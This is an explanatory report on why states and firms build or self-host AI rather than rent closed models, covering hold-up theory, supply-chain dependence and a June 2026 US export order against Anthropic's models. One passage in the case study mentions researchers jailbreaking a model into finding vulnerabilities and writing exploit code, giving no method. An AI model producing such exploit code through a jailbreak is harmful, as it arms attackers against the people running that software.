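# Why states and firms build their own AI instead of relying on the largest closed-model developers, and what this means for halting AI progress

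## Closed models, open weights and what it means to own an AI system

A few companies, nearly all of them American, develop the most capable artificial intelligence models and sell access to them over the internet without releasing the models themselves. A bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Jakarta that uses one sends its questions to the company's computers, and can do so only as long as the company and its government allow it. Many firms and states want AI they control. Some download a model and run it on their own machines, some train their own, and a growing number of governments fund what they call "sovereign AI". How much control they gain varies widely.

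The decisions of states and firms to build their own AI also matter to the 2026 public debate over whether to slow or halt the development of stronger AI. A halt has to cover everyone able to build such systems, so it matters who is trying to gain that ability and why.

### Weights

Developers train a language model by running a vast amount of text through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusting the numbers in those calculations until the network predicts text well. Further training turns this predictor into a model that follows instructions, writes code or carries out tasks. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, but the files that contain them fit on a portable disk. Anyone with the files and enough computers can run the model.

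Running a model to get answers is called inference. The developer pays a very large sum up front for training, while inference adds a small cost for every answer. Fine-tuning is further training of existing weights on chosen data, such as a hospital's records or a body of Indonesian text. It costs far less than training from scratch because the weights already contain the general learning, which is the expensive part.

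The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send it requests. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and adapt it, subject to a licence. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

The developer of a closed model can retire the version around which a customer built its software, raise the price, refuse a use or close the account. Someone who downloads open weights has a copy that the publisher can't take back, and that still works if the publisher goes bankrupt or its government forbids further releases. But the holder has to supply the computers and engineers to run and improve the model, and usually knows little about what it was trained on, since most publishers of open weights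 don't release their training data.

Private AI is AI that an organisation runs under its own control, on weights it holds and usually with its own data. "Sovereign AI" is a looser term. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, compares two definitions. The World Economic Forum's centres on less reliance on foreign technology, while IBM's centres on control of the whole set of components and applies to companies as well as nations. In the strict sense, sovereign AI is AI over which a state has control that no foreign government or firm can take away. Hardly any system meets that definition in every part, which is why CSET wants policymakers to talk about "partial sovereignty". A claim to sovereign AI is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which part of the system the claimant controls and how firmly.

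### Six steps of ownership

Levels of control over an AI system differ in who can switch it off, who can see the data that passes through it, and who can change the price. The table leaves out the user's own government, which can forbid any of these arrangements.

| Step | Who can switch it off | Who can see the data | Who can change the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting access to a closed model | The developer, its cloud host, and the governments over them | The developer and the cloud host, within contract and law | The developer, when the contract ends |
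| A foreign supplier's model in a local data centre | The supplier, through licence, updates and support; its government; the local operator | The operator, and the supplier if it manages the system | The supplier and the operator |
| Self-hosting open weights | Nobody outside, on owned machines; the landlord, on rented ones | The holder, and any landlord | Nobody for the weights already in hand; chip, cloud and power sellers for running them |
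| Fine-tuning open weights | As for self-hosting | As for self-hosting, plus any contractor who does the tuning | As for self-hosting, plus the cost of repeating the work on each new base model |
| Training a model from nothing | Chip and cloud suppliers until training ends; afterwards as for self-hosting | The trainer, and any landlord | Chip, cloud and power sellers |
| Owning the chips and the power as well | Nobody at once; chipmakers and their governments can refuse replacements | The owner | Chipmakers, at the next purchase |

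A customer can host a supplier's machines locally and still depend on that supplier. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, distinguish data localisation, which keeps records on machines inside the border, from data sovereignty, which also gives the state legal and physical control over the technology that stores and processes them. Governments often confuse the two, but a foreign firm can comply fully with a localisation law and still manage the data. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a report from the Tony Blair Institute, use the term "sovereignty as a service" for the localised clouds, compliance arrangements and hardware bundles that technology firms now sell, which can look like control while they deepen dependence. Chinese firms also sell such services. According to CSET, the developer Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" (an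 LLM is a large language model) to foreign governments, with Chinese models running on hardware at the customer's site. CSET names Malaysia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among the countries that can host AI locally this way and still depend on Chinese technology.

Having the weights makes the biggest difference. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has removed the outside party from all three columns, except for the bills for hardware and electricity. If it rents the servers from a cloud company, it has swapped one supplier for another, but the new one is easier to replace because the same files run in any suitable data centre.

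Fine-tuning changes what a model knows and how it behaves, but doesn't otherwise change its owner's position. It also makes the owner dependent on the base model's publisher, which is easy to overlook. The publisher can't recall an old release, but it can decline to publish the next one, and a ministry that has tuned a 2026 model may then have to keep using it for a long time. Singh and Sengupta add that an owner can gradually lose control after launch, because updates, retraining on user feedback and connections to outside services can each bring a foreign supplier back into a system that began without one.

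A state or firm that trains a model from scratch has a say over the data, languages and values that go into it, and doesn't have to trust another developer's choices. Training requires large numbers of advanced chips for weeks or months, so a supplier that withholds chips or cloud capacity can stop the project before it produces any weights. Developers that own their chips and power supply don't need a cloud provider or a utility, but they still depend on chipmakers.

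### The layers of supply

CSET uses a common description of AI as five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Data, talent and capital feed into all of them. Most national plans reach their limit at the chip layer. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. According to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025), a survey of national efforts, only the Dutch company ASML supplies these machines, and it does not sell them to China because of American pressure.

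Dale concludes from this chain that, on a strict reading, China is arguably the only sovereign AI nation, because it has domestic firms at every layer, although their chips lag. The United States has no maker of complete chip-printing machines, but it has influence over the countries that do, which Dale counts as sovereignty in practice. Other countries choose which layers to own. India develops models for its own languages and pays for public computing capacity, but much of the work runs on Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds and on Nvidia and AMD chips. France has its own developer, Mistral AI, which is building data centres in partnership with Nvidia.

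The layers also depend on one another. Singh and Sengupta include this in a formal model of a government dividing a budget among data, computing power, AI models and local norms. Control over AI models comes partly from direct spending on them and partly from a term that multiplies data capacity by computing capacity, so a country with plenty of one and very little of the other gains almost nothing from that term. They assume this relationship and don't test it, but it fits the fact that training an AI model requires both data and chips.

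### The market at the end of 2026

The strongest closed models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. The best open-weight models trail them by some months and are mostly Chinese. CSET credits China with nine of the top ten open models by quality, and lists DeepSeek and Alibaba among the country's leading developers. This is awkward for a state that wants to stop depending on American companies, because the best weights it can download for free were probably trained in China. The Chinese government cannot switch off a copy running abroad, but it could restrict the next release.

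Computing power is even more concentrated. Many policy papers, including those of CSET and the Tony Blair Institute, give the United States 75 per cent of the world total and China 15 per cent. These figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, and describe the clusters in its data as of May 2025. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported newer Epoch figures in October, which instead measure the computing power each country has acquired since 2022. The American share is 72 per cent over the whole period and 78 per cent for the first half of 2026, so the gap is widening if these figures are right. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because export controls and reliance on weaker chips hold it back.

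A data centre's owner may be based in another country, and one in Malaysia may well belong to Microsoft. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count of chip owners. The largest sites are rarer outside the United States than the totals suggest. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that three of the 60 or so biggest AI data centres open or under construction in July 2026 were in China. Song and colleagues found AI-specific data centres in 32 countries, so around 160 others have to use data centres abroad.

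By these numbers, there are two producer states, which host frontier developers, and many dependent states, which get frontier AI from abroad. Poleg's charts of Epoch's database of notable models show that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. The database is selective and might omit small national models, but few of these would change the total much.

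### From "AI nationalism" to "sovereign AI"

The British technology investor Ian Hogarth anticipated much of this in *AI Nationalism* in 2018. He predicted that machine learning would matter so much to economies and armies that governments would have to back national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. In his view, only the United States and China had leading AI companies, and any other country risked becoming "just a customer state". He quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected such countries to become economically dependent on whichever power supplied their software, and called this a new kind of colonialism. He also asked whether Britain should have stopped Google from buying the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, or should even reverse the sale.

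The shares of computing power above show how badly one part of Hogarth's essay has aged. He noted that the leading companies' computing bills, at hundreds of millions of dollars, were small beside government budgets, so in theory Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could compete directly with the two giants.

Dale traces the concept of "sovereign AI" to European debates on digital sovereignty and data protection around 2020, and its fame to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, who took it up on a call with investors in November 2023. Huang told governments that every country should have its own AI, trained on domestic data and built on local infrastructure, in what he called "AI factories". The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* linked that term to politicians' fondness for manufacturing. VentureBeat quotes Huang warning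 countries against exporting their knowledge and culture for somebody else to "resell AI back to them".

Lee's post on Nvidia's blog, *What Is Sovereign AI?*, then defined sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Its examples include French, Italian, Indian and Singaporean supercomputers, all built on Nvidia hardware, with 1,016 Nvidia chips in the French one. A country can meet this definition and still need permission from Nvidia and the US government to buy the next generation of chips.

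The post appeared in February 2024. *The sovereignty trap* (DFRLab, 2024) points out that by May, Nvidia was telling investors that sovereign AI was a line of business worth several billion dollars. Dale calls Huang's later criticism of Britain for lacking AI infrastructure "somewhat self-serving", since that infrastructure would consist largely of Nvidia chips. Huang has since left, after a resignation announced on 12 November 2026 (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026), but the business has not suffered. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year before. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises, a group much wider than governments, nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. The same filing mentions an agreement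 to buy Hugging Face, the main website from which people download open-weight models. Nvidia would then profit both from the chips used for self-hosting and from the website that supplies the models.

A seller's interest in the argument doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to check which dependencies any national programme removes and which it only shifts elsewhere.

### Three motives and the question of a halt

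Dale lists six reasons for wanting sovereign AI, from national security to language, and CSET groups them into national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. Three motives matter most for states and firms taken together. The first is productivity, since buyers expect AI, perhaps tuned on their own data, to get more work done. The second is secure access. Buyers fear that a supplier or its government will cut off the service or worsen the terms, and an export order in June 2026 made that fear concrete. The third is independence from the United States and China as a political aim in its own right.

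Different reasons for building AI call for different purchases. A state or firm that only wants productivity may do best by renting the strongest model available. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, goes further in the foreword to the report by Song and colleagues, arguing that failure to get and use the best systems is itself among the greatest threats to a country's sovereignty. Those who fear being cut off have reason to keep open weights and the machines to run them, at least as a reserve. Full independence from both the United States and China would also require making chips, which most states cannot do.

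The motives also differ in how compatible they are with a halt, which would stop the development of stronger models, or a slowdown (also called pacing), which would delay it or attach conditions to it. Neither would take away existing weights, so a firm that self-hosts last year's model could keep using it. The firm's downloads do nothing to advance the frontier, though its chip purchases help fund the industry that does. A halt would be harder on a state that is trying to catch up, because a halt today would freeze the current ranking, with two countries on top.

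In his essay, Hogarth predicted that an arms race between nations would speed up AI development and bring forward artificial general intelligence, a system that can do intellectual work of every kind. But he also argued that stronger positions for countries such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea would, in the longer term, make the world more likely to treat AI as a global public good.

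## Economic and political theory of depending on a supplier

Economists have tried since the 1930s to explain why a firm makes some things itself and buys others, and political scientists ask much the same about states and their imports. Both fields predict that a buyer will want to own what it uses when its supplier is hard to leave and someone can exploit that. AI meets this condition only in part, because customers can often switch easily from one AI company to another but can't so easily leave the American companies as a group.

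### Hold-up

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm does for itself whatever costs less to do internally than to buy. The cost of buying includes transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Oliver Williamson added in the 1970s that a buyer can make many suppliers compete for its business before it signs a contract, but has few alternatives once it has built its operations around one of them. The supplier can then try to reopen the terms.

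Economists call it hold-up when one side of a deal uses the other's lock-in to worsen the terms after the other has committed. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printer who installs a press and prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers all costs. The only other publisher in reach would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer little more than $3,500, and the printer does best to accept, even though this is almost $2,000 a day less than agreed. The printer can also hold up a publisher that has no other press at hand, by inventing a breakdown and demanding more money.

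The size of the threat depends on how long the customer can wait. Klein and colleagues point out that newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, since a book can wait a few weeks and can be printed on any press in the country. Similarly, a bank that uses AI to screen payments for fraud as they happen can't wait long for a new supplier, while a firm that uses it to translate old manuals can.

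With AI, most of the lock-in is on the customer's side. A developer's data centre can serve anybody, but the customer has written software around one model's behaviour, trained its staff to use it and put it through a security review. The sums at stake are often modest, though, because rival models accept similar requests, and a customer that can switch in a week has little to fear from a price rise. If the best model is worth 100 million a year to a firm and the next best, at the same price, is worth 97 million, the supplier can extract at most 3 million a year plus the cost of switching. The theory fits better when a customer has paid to fine-tune a closed model, because the developer keeps the tuned weights.

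A buyer can also protect itself without owning anything. It can sign a detailed contract, though no contract covers every event and courts are slow. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the lawsuits were still undecided, and the customers that had settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised. A buyer can also rely on the supplier's wish to keep its customers. A supplier behaves well as long as its future sales are worth more than a one-off gain from cheating, so this protection fails when the supplier expects no future sales.

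A long-term contract meant to prevent one party from exploiting the other can also make exploitation easier. In 1919 General Motors promised to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, so that Fisher could safely invest in specialised machines. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent to keep Fisher from exploiting the promise. Demand then soared, General Motors came to regard the price as far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors completed its purchase of Fisher in 1926. Coase later disputed that Fisher had exploited General Motors, but long-term contracts still carry this risk. A firm that commits to one AI developer for years in return for a discount gives up its main protection, the threat to leave.

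Reputation should restrain AI developers fairly well, since a company that exploits one customer alarms the others. But a developer close to insolvency may care more about this year's revenue than about goodwill, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the leading developers as commercially fragile, with borrowing far ahead of earnings. Neither contracts nor reputation protects customers when the supplier's government orders a cut-off, because the supplier has no choice.

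### What ownership changes

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out that the argument so far explains why contracts go wrong but not what ownership would fix, since a self-interested supplier doesn't become selfless when the customer buys the company and makes its owner an employee. They argued that ownership gives residual rights of control, the right to decide everything the contract leaves open. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Similarly, if an AI contract doesn't say when the developer may retire a model or which new uses it must allow, the developer decides.

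When one party gains these control rights, the other loses them, along with some of its reason to invest. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership more narrowly, as the right to exclude others from an asset. In its example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who charters the boat. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht and can replace the skipper, the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120, which is enough to justify the investment.

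A hospital deciding whether to clean up its records and retrain its staff around an AI model is in the chef's position. The more outside parties that can cut off its access afterwards, the smaller its share of the gains and the weaker its reason to start. Hart and Moore also conclude that one party should own assets that are useless apart. In their example, dividing ownership of the yacht's hull and galley only adds another party to bargain with. Weights and chips are also useless apart, but a company that rents out chips is easy to replace, so the rule matters less here than for the yacht, though it matters more for a state that can rent only from American clouds.

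Under the theory, an asset should belong to whoever makes the investment that matters most to it. For a frontier model's general abilities, that is clearly the developer, but for a system that depends on a hospital's own records and procedures, it may be the hospital. This suggests that the hospital should rent the general model and keep the data, the tests and any adaptations in-house.

The theory fits open weights badly because any number of parties can hold a copy of a file, whereas only one can own a press. Nobody can hold up anybody else over a published release, which favours the user. However, the publisher earns nothing directly from downloads, so it needs some other reason to pay for the next model.

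Holmström (1999) objects in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. This objection matters for a ministry that legally owns an AI model, because a contractor still has much of the bargaining power if only its engineers know how to run the model.

### A supplier that is also a rival

Hold-up theory usually assumes that a supplier only wants more money from its customer. But AI developers also compete with the software firms that rent their models, by selling finished products such as coding tools. A developer might gain from giving one of these firms late access or poor terms, because it could then win the firm's customers. It may also learn from the firm's use of its models which products sell.

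An old argument in antitrust economics is that a supplier with real market power has little reason to sabotage a customer, because it can already collect its profit through the price and would only lose a good customer. This is convincing when competing with the customer is a sideline for the supplier. It is weaker when the customer might one day replace the supplier, or when the supplier wants the customer's whole market.

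Farrell and Newman (2019) recount how, in the 1970s, First National City Bank (later Citibank) developed its own system for messages between banks and hoped to sell it to the others. Its competitors worried about becoming dependent on it, so a group of European and American banks built a shared system, SWIFT, which sent its first message in 1977. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks had escaped dependence on a rival without each building their own system, but SWIFT had become so central that governments could use it as a weapon.

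### Trade dependence and network hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the classic theory of trade as a source of power in 1945. In the 1930s Germany had bought so much from the small countries of south-eastern Europe that they could hardly do without its trade, while Germany could manage without any one of them. Hirschman used the term "influence effect" for the power a country gains from being able to stop a trade that the other side needs more. The AI trade is similarly lopsided, since a small country may find a supplier's service essential while accounting for a trivial share of that supplier's revenue.

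Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which a state uses trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases to reliable partners. Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, sees this effect in today's stockpiles of rare earths and in efforts to become self-sufficient in semiconductors. Downloaded model weights are also a kind of stockpile. Using them doesn't deplete them, but they fall behind as newer models appear.

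Farrell and Newman moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Networks tend to grow hubs, because newcomers connect to well-connected members and because large operators have lower costs. Businesses create hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone.

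To use a hub on its territory against other countries, a state needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States and its allies had these in finance, so they could monitor SWIFT traffic and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could make technology companies hand over data about foreigners but had no legal means of cutting other countries off.

The United States now has a legal mechanism for restricting foreign access to frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite lawyers' view that the American export order of June 2026 was the first to enforce export controls against access to a running model. Earlier doctrine generally did not treat a foreigner's remote use of American software services as an export. Monitoring requires no new doctrine, because a ministry's questions to a rented model reveal what the ministry is working on and pass through companies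 under the jurisdiction of American courts and agencies.

Changing AI suppliers is easier than leaving SWIFT. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with the banks that stay, so an alternative is useless until many others join, whereas a bank can change its AI model even if other banks keep the old one. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the hub in AI is "not a network but a handful of products" and the cloud services that run them. These products owe their position to scale and quality, and a rival that matches them can win customers one at a time. Farrell and Newman exempt markets with many suppliers, such as oil, from their theory, and AI would become more like those markets if good models came from many countries. For now, a firm that rents from two American developers is protected against a dispute with either company, but has little protection against action by the US government.

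Farrell and Newman also predict that the more a powerful state uses its hubs, the more other states will try to do without them. When the United States barred the Chinese firm ZTE from its supply chains, China began to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Allies could do more damage than adversaries by leaving, because they control important hubs of their own or could credibly build them.

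### A decision rule

These theories identify what a buyer should worry about but don't say how much to spend on it. A simple calculation can.

Let V be the yearly value of the best rented AI to its user, q the share of that value that a weaker fallback provides, p the yearly chance of a cut-off and T its length in years. C is the extra yearly cost of owning a replacement instead of renting, and S is the yearly cost of keeping the fallback on standby. The average yearly value of each choice is then:

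- Renting alone: V(1 − pT)
- Full replacement with an owned model: qV − C
- Renting with a standby: V(1 − pT) + pTqV − S

Full replacement is better than renting alone if the expected loss from cut-offs exceeds the permanent loss of quality plus the extra cost, or pTV > (1 − q)V + C. A standby is better than renting alone if its expected value during cut-offs exceeds its cost, or pTqV > S.

Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier's AI is worth 100 million a year to a firm, the firm's own model would be 85 per cent as good, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a one-month cut-off. The expected loss from cut-offs is 100 million × 0.1 ÷ 12, or about 0.83 million a year. If the firm replaced the supplier entirely, it would avoid this loss but lose 15 million a year because its own model is worse, even if owning cost no more than renting. Keeping its own model on standby would save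 85 per cent of the expected loss, or about 0.71 million a year. If the standby costs 0.5 million a year, the firm gains about 0.21 million.

Frequent cut-offs do little to strengthen the case for full replacement. A firm that replaces the rented service instead of keeping a standby gives up quality whenever the rented service is working. In the example, this lost quality costs 14.9 million a year, and it would still cost 7.5 million if the service were down for half of every year. Fear of a cut-off therefore justifies a standby much more readily than replacement, provided that the standby works when the firm needs it.

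The table shows the average yearly loss, in millions, when one assumption changes at a time. Losses are relative to an uninterrupted rented service that costs the same as owning.

| Situation | Renting alone | Renting with a standby | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month cut-off, 10 per cent yearly chance | 0.83 | 0.63 | 15 |
| The cut-off lasts a year | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Each one-month cut-off does a further 200 million of damage | 20.8 | 0.63 | 15 |
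| Renting costs 20 million a year more than owning | 20.8 | 20.6 | 15 |

People who run hospitals, power grids or armies typically fear a cut-off that does heavy damage. Renting alone is then reckless, but a standby is still far cheaper than full replacement if it starts in time to prevent the damage. With these numbers, the standby would have to fail about seven times in ten before full replacement became the better choice. An untested standby could fail that often. So could one that relies on rented chips, since everyone else who lost access would want the same chips in the same week. A standby for critical services therefore needs its own machines and regular drills, and 0.5 million may not pay for them.

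High prices affect the decision differently, because the user pays them every year whether or not anyone cuts it off. In the example, full replacement becomes the best choice once renting costs about 14.4 million a year more than owning. The risk of exposing secrets is also ongoing. A defence ministry that sends its plans through a foreign company's computers runs that risk daily, and keeping a standby system does not reduce it. Monitoring is therefore a better argument than cut-offs for giving up rented AI altogether, but only for secret work. A ministry can run its intelligence analysis on its own machines and still rent a stronger model to draft unclassified documents.

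The rule leaves out bargaining. A locked-in customer with no fallback might accept price rises that took most of the 100 million. A customer whose fallback is 85 per cent as good and costs the same can leave once the supplier asks for much more than 15 million extra. Klein and colleagues predicted that buyers would keep standby facilities partly for this reason, including ones "otherwise not worthwhile". They counted the expense as a waste caused by distrust. It is a waste for the economy as a whole, but the individual buyer may still be right to pay it.

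The rule also averages over good and bad years, which a state may refuse to do when a bad year could bring war. Cut-offs are most likely in a conflict, which is also when AI may be worth most to the state. In that case, multiplying the average chance of a cut-off by the average value of access understates the danger.

### The case for staying dependent

The standard economic advice is that countries gain by specialising in what they do relatively well and buying the rest. A small country has few engineers who can train large models. If they spend three years building a weaker version of something already on sale, they can't spend that time improving the country's hospitals or tax office.

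Economies of scale make the argument for relying on a supplier stronger for AI than for most goods, because training is a fixed cost. If a model costs a billion to train and 10,000 organisations use it, each one's share is 100,000. If ten countries each train their own, they spend ten billion in total on ten similar models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that staying at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much every year as the year before, which compounds to a factor of eight to 43 over three years. A state that matched the frontier once would soon fall behind unless it kept multiplying its budget.

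The objection applies much more to training than to ownership in general. A user of open weights pays only to run them, and the economies of scale there are smaller, though sharing machines does leave them idle less often. States can also pool their efforts, as the banks did with SWIFT. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regional pooling for small and middle powers, along with negotiated access guarantees, local control of inference and open weights as a hedge. They think only a few states can train models at the leaders' pace.

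A halt to frontier development would weaken the scale objection. While the frontier keeps moving, the fallback loses value and q falls unless the owner keeps replacing it. If a halt froze the strongest models but let weaker ones catch up, q would rise towards one, and both standbys and full replacement would become more attractive. A halt that also stopped the weaker models would leave the gap between the two unchanged.

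The last argument for dependence is that the supplier needs its customers too. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, liberal theorists of interdependence, held that global networks make countries vulnerable to each other and so discourage coercion. AI developers want foreign revenue to help recover their huge fixed costs. Cutting off foreign customers hurts the developers immediately and sends those customers to competitors. This gives the companies a strong motive to lobby against export restrictions, but a weaker one to fight for any single small country, and the officials who order a cut-off don't bear the companies' losses. A bloc the size of the European Union has much more bargaining power than its members have separately.

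Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that promises are enough, and cite satellite navigation as an example. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Although Europe had been allied with the United States for decades, it still built its own system, Galileo.

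## Cases in which access was withdrawn or could have been

Hold-up theory is mostly about suppliers that exploit their customers. In the most complete test of it in AI so far, the supplier wanted to keep selling, but its own government stopped it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find flaws in their own software. On Friday 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United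 States and those working for Anthropic.

The letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no licence and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. So the company switched both models off that evening, without notice, for all customers, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Anthropic's other models, including the recent Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

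The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the worry to researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The models it tried included Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that Commerce has no power to switch off.

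Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, and Commerce didn't publish its evidence when it acted. James Lewis, a technology specialist writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, also thought officials had overstated the added risk, since at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to those of the United States. Tech Policy Press mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That fear would help explain the order, but the report relies on a single source.

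Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as punishment for a company that had already quarrelled with the Trump administration, while others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return "as soon as possible".

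### The disputed legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for something. The department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese buyers, but a letter this broad was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

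The letter cited two provisions. One lets the government put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that also applied to civilians in Canada.

Lawyers also doubted that a foreigner who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* starts from the rule that giving a foreign national access to technology inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers (distillation). But the same rules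 exempt software in the form that computers execute, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count as a release when the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't.

Commerce's own advisory opinions also suggest that it lacks power over remote access. Mayer Brown cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce that power, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks it now.

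Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the case may never settle the question. The order's weak legal basis did little to help customers anyway, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and lawsuits take months.

### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for American organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*, and Fable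 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Glasswing partners abroad waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

As concessions, Anthropic trained a new filter and promised government agencies early access to future models that matter for national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. The filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

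*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and that the company complied. OpenAI did not have to withdraw access from anyone, and the request attracted much less attention than the order to Anthropic, but the effect on a foreign bank waiting for the new model was much the same.

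### Who lost what

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it heavily.

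Most customers could also go back to the model they had used the week before. The firm in the earlier example values the best rented AI at 100 million a year. It would lose about 4.9 million if it had no AI for 18 days, but only about half a million if it could use Opus 4.8 and that model was 90 per cent as useful. On these assumptions, a government that ordered Anthropic to withdraw every model from foreigners would do roughly ten times as much damage as one that left Opus 4.8 available, before counting any harm from interrupted services.

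Mythos users had fewer alternatives. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could scan their systems for weaknesses. They included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A hospital that stops scanning for three weeks may suffer no harm, or it may miss a flaw that an attacker then finds. Nobody has published a count of such cases.

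### Allied reactions and the "trusted partners" talks

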